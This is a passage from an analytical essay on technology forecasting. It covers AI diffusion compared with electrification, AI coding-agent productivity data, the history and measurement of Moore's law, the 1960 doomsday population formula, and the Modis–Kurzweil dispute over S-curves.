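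The American factories of the 1920s are a better-documented case of mixed causes. David and Wright deny that electric motors alone produced the surge in productivity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration, which had brought more than a million Europeans a year in the decade before 1914. After 1920, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers had a strong reason to save labor and keep experienced workers, and electrified factories made both easier. Regulation also mattered, because electric utilities largely escaped the control of town governments and built regional networks, which made power cheaper. A forecaster who credited the motor with the whole surge would expect too much from it in a country with low wages and small local power companies.

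### From AI models to everyday work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew on this history in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades, even if the models keep improving quickly. In a talk of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan divides the route from a new method to a changed economy into four stages.

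| Stage | Example | Usual evidence | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd onto the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

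METR's time horizon belongs in the first row. On this view, a forecaster who extrapolates it learns something about methods but much less about the other three stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users tried one on a given day.

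That figure is weaker evidence of slow human learning than it seems, because users had to choose the thinking models themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing for users. Much of the apparent slowness was due to an awkward menu, a problem that this one release largely fixed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. This is consistent, since their argument concerns the later stages, but it means the thesis must be tested against evidence about adoption and output.

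### More code than software

Some of the best evidence on output comes from programming, where AI tools spread early and each stage of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table gives the increase over each developer's previous activity, about six months after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request asks colleagues to review changes and merge them, and a release is a finished version for users.

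| Output | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The rows add up to the headline result of about 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more releases. These totals aren't quite comparable, because the release figure excludes agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits rise by about 140 percent, which is still far more than releases.

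Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the people who still have to review the code, test it and decide what to publish. In their model, the "elasticity of substitution" between AI-assisted output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, so more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. If the two have equal weight (a simplification), final output is Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is the AI-assisted output and H is the human work. In the next table, H stays at 1 while A keeps doubling.

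| AI-assisted output (A) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output (Y) | 1 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

The top row grows exponentially, while the bottom row soon stops growing. Someone who measured progress only by lines of code would forecast an explosion of software. The limit on the bottom row holds only as long as people do the second part of the work at the old pace, and it would rise if AI took over some of that work.

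Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps had multiplied since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

These results leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more. People may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate the benefit. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, also made 23 percent more commits afterward. The economists also cite a randomized trial from 2025 in which AI tools made experienced developers 19 percent less productive. The trial used older tools, but it shows that even the first stage of the gain was recently in dispute.

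### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

Defenders of a faster timetable can reply that, unlike the electric motor, AI doesn't require an office to install new wiring or move to a new building, and that it can do part of the reorganizing itself.

The first difference is real. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion "slightly faster", and some figures suggest more than slightly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. By November, about 41 percent of people in a separate survey said they used generative AI for work. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates from more than 30 million commits that AI writes 29 percent of American developers' Python functions.

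The counts of firms are lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share using AI at between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026. Joining these figures to the earlier ones and extending the line would be wrong, because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It had asked about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in any business function, so some firms may count as users only because of the new wording.

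A firm also counts as using AI even if only one part of it does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when larger employers count for more. It also reports that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

A fairer comparison with electricity would measure how much of the work AI does. Narayanan's talk estimates that generative AI is used in 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American working hours and that this raises labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, assuming each of those hours becomes 25 percent more productive. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power almost two decades after the first power stations. At the upper estimate, AI came close to that share within about three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An hour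 in which someone uses AI is not an hour of work done by AI, so the measures differ, but AI's early spread still looks much faster. However, most of the productivity gain from motors came after they supplied half of factory power, and these figures don't show how long AI will take to reach a comparable share of work.

There is also some evidence for the second difference. Autocomplete only helps a developer write code, while agents that work alone prepare a whole pull request, and these agents raised pull requests by more than commits. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the effect on commits rose sharply after a better model arrived in late 2025. Demirer and colleagues think the new model explains this better than the users' growing experience does. A better AI model can take on more of the steps that slow a programmer down, whereas a better motor would not have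 redesigned the factory around it.

Even so, a person usually has to review a pull request before it goes into a product. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, that the economists expect better AI to ease such bottlenecks. Demirer makes an exception for work that depends on technical or institutional knowledge. He also advises managers to form smaller teams and move people to the later stages of a project. Someone with authority over the staff has to make these changes, and factory owners faced the same kind of task in the 1920s.

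New companies could avoid part of this delay by organizing themselves around AI from the start. Many gains from electricity came in newly built plants, and starting a software company costs far less than building a factory. If such companies won customers quickly, older firms would have to reorganize or shrink. Use of new apps is flat, which gives no sign of this yet, but the data cover only consumer software and browser extensions well.

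Public institutions face less competitive pressure to change quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. An AI system might design a replacement in weeks, but governments would still have to pay for it, and regulators would have to be convinced it was safe.

A forecast based on AI research itself might not depend on any of these institutions, because AI companies could use their own systems long before airports did. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that limits outside the technology would still hold if AI systems began to improve themselves, but they acknowledge in a footnote that such self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

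## Does Moore's law show that technology advances by its own logic?

Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled about every one to two years, is the model for most singularity curves. It is also the best case for technological determinism, the view that technology follows a path of its own, because chips kept improving for half a century through recessions, changes in which company led the industry, and the spread of manufacturing from the United States to Asia. But the law has meant several different things since 1965, and some of its regularity comes from changes in what people counted.

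### What Moore claimed

In 1965, the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the Californian chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to write about the future of the industry. His argument was mostly about costs. Making a simple chip cost about the same however many components it held, so adding components made each one cheaper. But silicon has random defects, and the more of a chip's surface engineers use, the more likely a defect is to ruin it. So as the number of components grows, the cost per component falls and then rises. Moore claimed that the number with the lowest cost per component had doubled every year. He saw no reason for the doubling to stop for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 in 1975.

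Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that Moore had merged two arguments, one based on cost curves and the other on actual chips. The cost curves showed that the number of components per chip at which each component cost least was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965, a doubling every 15 or 16 months. At that rate, the number would have reached only about 11,000 by 1975. Moore got the yearly doubling from a handful of actual chips, which he presented as the cheapest of their time, although the last was still under development at Fairchild.

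By 1975, Moore had co-founded Intel, and he told a conference of engineers that the industry had kept to his forecast. Since 1959, the most complex chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer components had made them about 32 times denser. Together these changes explain a 640-fold increase in the number of components per chip. Moore needed to explain a 64,000-fold increase, so he credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as tighter layouts. Tuomi is rightly suspicious of this calculation. Moore's example was a charge-coupled device, a new type of memory chip that stored 16,384 bits and that Intel soon stopped making. He plotted it at roughly 32,000 components and then calculated as if it had 64,000.

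Tuomi concludes that the 1965 forecast was wrong, but few technology forecasts come as close over a decade. A chip with 16,000 components is only two doublings short of the number predicted for ten years later, and one with 32,000 is one doubling short.

Moore also revised the forecast in 1975. Charge-coupled devices left almost no wasted space for designers to recover, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by 1980. When these devices failed commercially, doubling slowed almost at once to the rate he had predicted, sooner than he expected. He had also changed the quantity being forecast, from the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip to the number on the most complex chips available.

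### Where eighteen months came from

Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that he could find hardly any from that period that came close to the limit of what was possible. Manufacturing had improved faster than designers could find products that used so many components. Leaving out the simpler chips was reasonable on a graph of the limit. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph in *Science* with a label that suggested it described chips in general. Readers saw almost two decades of unbroken growth. When Moore plotted Intel's chips from 1977 and 1978, most fell below the curve by a factor of between ten and a thousand.

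The popular doubling time of 18 months appears in neither of Moore's forecasts. "I never said 18 months," he told an interviewer. "I said one year, and then two years." He thought that a colleague at Intel had arrived at the figure by combining the two-year doubling with the increase in clock speed. Tuomi doubts this explanation, because people were already using the figure in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. Even historians of technology repeat the figure, as Misa (2019) does in *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)*, which attributes it to Moore's 1975 forecast.

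| Version | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 1 year at first, 2 years from about 1980 |
| Common in the 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months |
| Common from about 1990 | Processing power of a microprocessor | 18 months |
| Common later in the 1990s | Computing power at a fixed price | 18 months |

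Kurzweil's forecast depends on something like the last row, which is the furthest from Moore's data. Studies available around 1990 found that computer prices, adjusted for quality, had been falling by 20 to 30 percent a year. Tuomi converts these rates into halving times of 45 and 32 months, but those are the doubling times for a quantity that grows by 20 or 30 percent a year. A price that falls at these rates halves every 37 or 23 months. His conclusion still holds, since prices would have to fall by 37 percent a year to halve every 18 months.

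### How steady was it?

Paul Ceruzzi, a historian of computing and spaceflight at the Smithsonian Institution, thought his colleagues had dismissed determinism too easily. In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005), he argues that the steadiness of Moore's law should make them take it seriously.

Tuomi writes that Moore's law "never was valid". By his figures, the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors grew unevenly, doubling about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, every 33 months after the introduction of the 80386 in the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

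That goes too far, because the long-run trend in the same data is quite regular. Tuomi reports that Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and that its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, only 24 percent too high, while doubling every 18 months would have given about 1.5 billion. The steadiness Ceruzzi describes holds over decades, but not over the five or ten years that a company or government might plan for.

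Intel also partly caught up with the trend by putting more memory on its processors. In 1998, its 300-megahertz Celeron had 7.5 million transistors, and a version with added memory, released a couple of months later, had 19 million. Memory packs transistors more densely than the rest of a processor, so the count rose without a comparable advance in manufacturing.

Memory chips kept a steadier pace. Between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, the density of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, doubled about every 26 months. That trend accounts for about three-quarters of the variation among 43 chips.

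### From forecast to schedule

In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that a technical trend can persist partly because the people who produce it expect it to and act accordingly. This explanation does not require technology to advance by its own logic.

Suppose everyone in the industry expects memory chips with four times the capacity in three years. A computer company designs its next machine around them. Because development takes years, chip equipment companies start work on tools precise enough to make the chips, and chemical companies start on the materials. A chipmaker that misses the date has customers waiting for a product it can't supply. Meanwhile, its rivals sell in large volumes, which lowers their costs, so prices have already dropped by the time it enters the market. A chipmaker that tries to get far ahead finds that its suppliers' tools aren't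 ready and its customers have no machine that needs the chip. Each company does best by aiming for the date it expects the others to meet. When most of them meet it, they have more reason to trust the next date.

Around 1980, most American companies developing the 64-kilobit memory chip tried to move too fast. They built in new techniques that they would need for the following generation, and ran into delays. Japanese companies upgraded their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. In the 1970s, when a few American companies supplied most of the world's memory, a delay like this would probably have held up the whole generation of chips. Japan's government had helped create the new competition by paying about a quarter of a billion dollars, 40 percent of the cost, for a joint research program of five electronics companies from 1976 to 1979.

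The industry later wrote its expectations into roadmaps, which specified the dimensions of future chips years in advance. Christophe Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps, first national and then international. As Misa puts it, semiconductor companies "all aimed exactly where their peers were aiming". In *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (2017), the historian Cyrus Mody shows how far the effort reached into American universities and government agencies. From 1987 the Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year to Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers.

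Tuomi rejects the idea that the law drove the industry. He attributes the rapid progress to unusual economic conditions, in which customers bought almost everything the chipmakers could produce. He also shows how little people agreed about what the law was. The 2001 roadmap defined it as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term forecasts for microprocessors on a doubling every three years. This inconsistency probably did little harm to coordination, because equipment makers needed to know what line width was required and when, and the roadmap gave both.

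Timing is a bigger problem for the view that Moore's law was self-fulfilling. The American industry produced its first roadmap in the early 1990s, and Moore recalled that nobody was planning a business around his 1975 forecast. Shared expectations can therefore explain the later decades much better than the first. They also can't overcome physical limits. In the 1990s, Intel expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz by 2011. The whole industry wanted this, but by the mid-2000s heat had stalled clock speeds at less than half that.

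### Eighteen times the effort

If the doubling time stayed roughly constant while the work got harder, the cost of each doubling must have risen. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this rise in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They added up research spending by chipmakers and their equipment suppliers and divided the total by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Keeping up the pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Since transistor counts grew at about the same rate, research productivity (progress from a fixed amount of effort) had fallen to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

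A simple model gives an idea of what would have happened without the extra researchers. Let A be the number of transistors on a chip relative to 1971 and E the research effort relative to 1971. Suppose that chips become harder to improve the further they have come, so that

growth rate of A = 0.347 × E × A^(−0.194).

The first number is the growth rate for a two-year doubling, and the exponent makes the model need 18 times the effort by 2014.

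| | Effort rises 18-fold | Effort stays at the 1971 level |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in transistors, 1971–2014 | 3 million-fold | 1,100-fold |
| Doubling time in 2014 | 2 years | 7.8 years |

In the model, if research effort had stayed constant, the best microprocessor of 2014 would have had about 2.5 million transistors, fewer than Intel's Pentium of 1993. The actual loss would probably have been smaller. If many of the extra researchers duplicated one another's work, doing without them would have slowed progress less than the model implies.

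A determinist can reply that the effort was part of the process. Better chips found more uses, the extra sales paid for more research, and the research produced better chips. This plausibly explains how the industry paid for more researchers, but their number can't keep growing at the same rate indefinitely. An 18-fold increase in 43 years is about 7 percent a year. At that rate, if the total workforce grows by 1 percent a year, the share of it working on chips has to double about every 12 years. At some point customers, investors or governments will decide that another doubling isn't worth the price.

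### Trends nobody was aiming at

In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (The Technium), Kelly accepts that companies used the curve as a schedule but denies that this is why the curve exists. He quotes two people who disagree with him. Moore called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Carver Mead, the engineer who named it, said it was "about human belief".

Kelly replies that similar trends began before anyone could have aimed at them. The capacity of magnetic disks has grown exponentially since 1956, nine years before Moore's article. The biophysicist Rob Carlson plotted an exponential fall in the cost of reading DNA, and reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for such a trend. Kurzweil estimated how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy and found exponential growth since 1900, as computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and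 then chips.

Kelly also offers a physical reason. Mead calculated in the late 1960s that a smaller transistor switches faster, uses less power and costs less. Airliners and skyscrapers, by contrast, need more energy and materials as they get larger. Kelly therefore expects steady exponential improvement mainly in technologies that people can make smaller.

The physical reason is good. Shared expectations can't explain why engineers could keep shrinking transistors for decades, but physics can, because transistors worked better as they got smaller. Kelly's evidence for trends that nobody steered is weaker. The trend in disk storage began before Moore's law had a name, but by his own account IBM set the pace of improvement at about 25 percent a year for 35 years because that rate protected its profits. When competitors began to improve faster, IBM moved to 60 percent.

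Kurzweil's curve begins long before any roadmap. But when the economist William Nordhaus (2007) measured the performance and cost of computing over a century and a half, he found that progress became much faster around the Second World War, when governments began to pay for electronic computers to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. The long rise in Kurzweil's data shows that people in 1900 wanted cheaper calculation and could already find ways to provide it, but not that the pace was independent of how hard they tried.

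Chips improved less steadily before the industry began to plan around Moore's law. If the steady pace came from the technology itself, it should have been at least as steady then. The best chips fell below Moore's curve in the late 1960s, and Moore had to change its slope in 1975. The pace became more regular after about 1980, when companies had settled on a few standard products and production methods and were competing across borders. Part of the new regularity may come from better measurement, because standard products are easier to compare. This history suggests that physics made rapid progress possible, while the industry's organization did much to keep it steady.

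Kelly also cited solar panels and batteries to refute the appeal to belief. He wrote in 2009 that investors would have loved a Moore's law for solar power, but believing in one had not produced it. But during the 2010s solar modules became about 90 percent cheaper, halving in price about every three years, and battery packs for electric cars fell in price nearly as much. German subsidies and Chinese factories contributed a lot to the fall in solar prices. Batteries still store only modestly more energy per kilogram than they did, so Kelly was right about their density but not about their cost. The solar case suggests that a large, sustained effort can speed up a trend that seemed naturally slow.

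Kelly considers the direction of Moore's law inevitable but writes that "its slope is not", because the slope depends on money and institutions. The slope matters most for a dated forecast. In one of his examples, the cost of sending data over long distances halved every 79 months until about 1993 and every 12 months after deregulation and the spread of optical fiber. A thousandfold fall takes 66 years at the first rate and 10 at the second. Someone could accept everything Kelly says about inevitability and still not know which rate to expect.

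### Chip scaling in 2026

People have often announced the end of Moore's law too early. In 1978 and again in 1988, IBM scientists predicted that it would last ten more years. More recently, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *The End of Moore's Law* that it was over after fifty years, and he expected its end to create new opportunities for designers. Yet according to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, in 2017 chips with 30 billion transistors still fit Moore's 1975 prediction.

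Whether Moore's law still holds in 2026 depends on which version of the law one uses. Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometer" process in late 2025. Such names no longer refer to any dimension on the chip. TSMC says the process fits about 15 percent more transistors into the same area than the version of its 3-nanometer process that it introduced two years earlier, whereas a new generation once fitted in about twice as many.

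Manufacturers have kept transistor counts growing by joining chips together. Nvidia's largest processor had 21 billion transistors in 2017. Its Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion, so the count doubled about every two years. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, each about as large as the printing equipment allows. The count for a single piece doubled about every three years. On Moore's original measure, the cost per component, the slowdown may have come sooner, since some industry estimates show little or no fall in the cost of a transistor since about 2012.

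Kelly predicted this kind of change in the measure. He wrote that when one trend flattens, people begin to care about something else and plot that instead, so Moore's law, "redefined", never ends. Buyers of AI chips probably do care more about the whole package than about one piece of silicon. But forecasters who can choose a new quantity whenever the old one slows will nearly always find one that is growing fast, and its growth won't be evidence that the original trend continued.

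Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors, compared with more than twenty companies in the early 2000s, and a leading factory costs over $20 billion. The industry published the last edition of its international roadmap in 2016, and the broader roadmap that replaced it no longer centers on shrinking transistors. A forecaster who extends the curve of computing power to 2045 is therefore also predicting that somebody will keep paying for increasingly expensive improvements, and that engineers will find enough of them once transistors can't shrink further.

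## Does a trend that fits the past justify a forecast?

By Kurzweil's count, the trend in computing power has lasted for more than a century, but even a longer trend can produce a false forecast. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to almost two thousand years of world population figures. They reported in *Science* that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

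### A forecast that worked for thirty years

The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve that fitted best was

N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the date in years. This is a hyperbola. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time left until late 2026 halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time should have shrunk to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

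Von Foerster and his colleagues also had a reason for choosing a hyperbola. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can talk to each other and cooperate, so the researchers supposed that a larger population would be better at keeping itself alive. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, the population follows a hyperbola.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates. The third row shows the much simpler forecast one would have made by assuming that growth would continue at its average 1950s rate.

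| | 1975 | 1990 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula of 1960 (billions) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 26.6 |
| Actual population (billions) | 4.1 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Steady growth at the 1950s rate (billions) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Yearly growth, formula | 1.9% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 14% |
| Yearly growth, actual | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The formula was 12 percent too low in 1975, matched the true figure in about 1994, and was 12 percent too high in 2000. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby could still title an article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, finds that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday.

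By then the forecast had already failed, as the last two rows show. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that population growth peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. The formula assumed that the growth rate would keep rising, but the real rate fell. However, population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, and the formula's total took three decades to catch up. In 1990, that total was still 6 percent too low, although the formula's growth rate was one and a half times the real one. Comparing growth rates instead of totals would have revealed the failure much sooner.

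The researchers were confident partly because 2026 was only about 4 percent further along the calendar than their data. But a forecast that extends only a little past its data in time can still go far beyond any population for which there is evidence. By their formula, population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and would double more than three times again by 2020.

### What the margin of error leaves out

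Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster and his colleagues named 13 November as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. They gave their date a margin of error of 5.5 years in either direction, which was far too narrow. The margin measures how widely the population estimates scatter around the curve, assuming the curve is correct. It doesn't account for the chance that population will stop following the curve, or that another curve fits about as well.

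The old population estimates are compatible with very different forecasts. The original equation gives an infinite population in 2026, but the web page *End of the world in 2026?* suggests trying an exponent of 1.17 and an infinite population around 2100, which also fits the estimates reasonably well. If both curves start from the same population in 1958, the original gives 26.6 billion people in 2020, while the other gives 5.3 billion. A companion page, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a ceiling to the equation so that the population never becomes infinite, and again gets a reasonable fit.

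Critics at the time saw that the forecast was wrong, but some were wrong about why or when it would fail. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), the demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that events would show it to be unreliable in record time. Instead, it stayed close to the true population for three decades. Demographers also objected that the population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This proves that the formula must fail at some point, but the formula's doubling time doesn't drop below nine months until 2025, when it already predicts more than 100 billion people.

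A better objection was that a curve of total population doesn't show the causes of growth. The economic demographer Dean Spears explained to Popular Science that population rose because more children survived, not because families had more of them. Child mortality can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. A forecaster could learn this from records of births and deaths. Two years before the *Science* paper, United Nations demographers, who projected births and deaths separately, had published a forecast of about 6.3 billion people for 2000.

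Cohen also says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula did not, but the paper called for a way to hold families to just over two children. The doomsday date was therefore conditional on growth continuing as before, and in 1962 the same researchers published a follow-up titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". They wrongly expected birth control on that scale to be extraordinarily difficult. Birth rates fell in most of the world, including countries whose governments did little to lower them.

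### Why early data can't show a ceiling

Population growth began to slow before it reached any physical limit. Many forecasters expect technologies to slow gradually as they approach such a limit, following an S-curve, but an S-curve shows little sign of the limit until late.

Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve L with a ceiling C. Far enough back in time, the curve is almost identical to an exponential, E. The two are related by

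L = C × E / (C + E).

The S-curve (L) falls short of the exponential (E) by the fraction 1 − L/E. Substituting L = CE/(C + E), where C is the ceiling, gives E/(C + E), which equals L/C. So the shortfall is the share of the ceiling already reached. At 5 percent of the ceiling, the S-curve is 5 percent below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50 percent below.

The next table shows two S-curves that match the same exponential at first but have different ceilings.

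| Exponential | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 33 | 50 | 91 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 48 | 91 | 500 |

The population estimates of 1960 typically missed the fitted curve by about 7 percent. With that much scatter, nobody could tell the three rows apart in the first two columns, and it's doubtful that anyone could in the third. The problem is worse in practice, because a forecaster has to estimate the true exponential from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential will account for much of the shortfall.

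The uncertainty shrinks once the curve has clearly begun to bend. In 1994, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis simulated many S-curves with random errors and estimated their ceilings by curve fitting. As a rule of thumb, when the data covered at least half the growth and individual points were accurate to 10 percent, the true ceiling lay within 20 percent of the estimate nine times out of ten. By that stage, though, the quantity can at most double before it reaches the ceiling, so the method is most accurate when the least growth remains to be forecast.

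### Modis against Kurzweil

Modis, a physicist by training, thinks that technological growth is already falling below an exponential curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that every natural process of exponential growth turns out to be an S-curve, and that once the curve starts to deviate from the exponential, only about a factor of ten of growth remains. The factor of ten follows from the relation above if "starts to deviate" means a shortfall of 10 percent, since the quantity is then at a tenth of its ceiling. With better data, someone might notice a shortfall of 1 percent, when a factor of a hundred would remain. Before anyone notices a shortfall, the rule sets no upper limit on growth.

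Most of Modis's evidence was that particular trends had slowed, including the American economy, Moore's law and the spread of the internet. His internet forecast shows how an S-curve can mislead. He expected American internet use to level off near 72 percent of the population, based on its growth so far, and in 2012 he declared the internet rush over "for the time being". By the early 2020s, more than 90 percent of Americans were online. Use had to level off somewhere, since it can't exceed 100 percent, but he put the ceiling too low. The early data came mostly from people using computers at home or at work. Smartphones and cheaper connections later brought in people who would have stayed offline if his forecast had been right.

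Kurzweil replied, in a response printed with Modis's chapter, that he had never denied that individual technologies follow S-curves. His law of accelerating returns concerns the long-run growth produced when one S-curve follows another, which by his count had happened at least four times in computing. He called the number of internet users irrelevant, because the number of people doing anything will level off. He proposed calculations per second per dollar as the proper measure for computing, and that measure had shown no slowdown.

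This is a good answer to most of Modis's examples, but it relies on a narrower law than the one Kurzweil described to Dertouzos, which applied to technology in general. In the reply to Modis, the law covers only the price, performance and capacity of information technologies, so the economy, nuclear power and population are no longer evidence for or against it.

Modis also responds to the idea of successive S-curves, arguing that small S-curves fit inside a larger one, which itself levels off. Kurzweil dismisses this as irrelevant, but it is the main point in dispute, because a succession of S-curves can either keep rising or level off. Suppose the first technology reaches a level of 10. In the first row of the table, each successor raises the ceiling tenfold. In the second, the tenfold gain shrinks to its square root with each new technology.

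| Technology | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | None |
| Shrinking gains | 10 | 32 | 56 | 75 | 87 | 100 |

Up to 2012, computing looked much more like the first row. But we can't infer from that how much the next technology will add, or whether it will arrive on time. Long-distance travel also went through a succession of technologies, from steamers to propeller aircraft to jets. Someone looking at that record in 1960 would have had good reason to expect faster airliners. The next step, the supersonic Concorde, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it was expensive to run and had no successor. Kurzweil could reply that airliners are not information technologies. That difference may matter, because shrinking a transistor once made it cheaper as well as faster. But the forecast would then rest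 more on the physics of transistors than on the pattern of succession.

He also argues that physical limits are too distant to matter. He estimates that the price-performance of computing could still improve by a factor of trillions. A trillionfold improvement is 40 doublings, which would take until about 2052 at one doubling a year. An S-curve with that ceiling would stay within about 10 percent of the exponential until the last few doublings. So if his estimate is right, the ceiling wouldn't undermine a forecast for 2045, though the rising cost of each improvement still might.

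Kurzweil also cites better software as a way around the limits of chips. He points to the mathematician Martin Grötschel's account of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Gains like this can't continue for every task. Sorting a list by comparing its items, for example, requires a minimum number of comparisons, and von Neumann's 1945 method already came close to that minimum.

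Fisher and Severini say that people who disagree about the future of AI differ less in technical knowledge than in the metaphors and "folk theories" through which they see history. That fits the dispute between Modis and Kurzweil fairly well. Each has a favorite picture of growth and finds examples of it. But how often technological trends continue is partly an empirical question that one can test on old data without adopting either picture.

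### Popper on trends and new knowledge

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no record of past trends can justify a forecast on its own. He was attacking the idea that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course.

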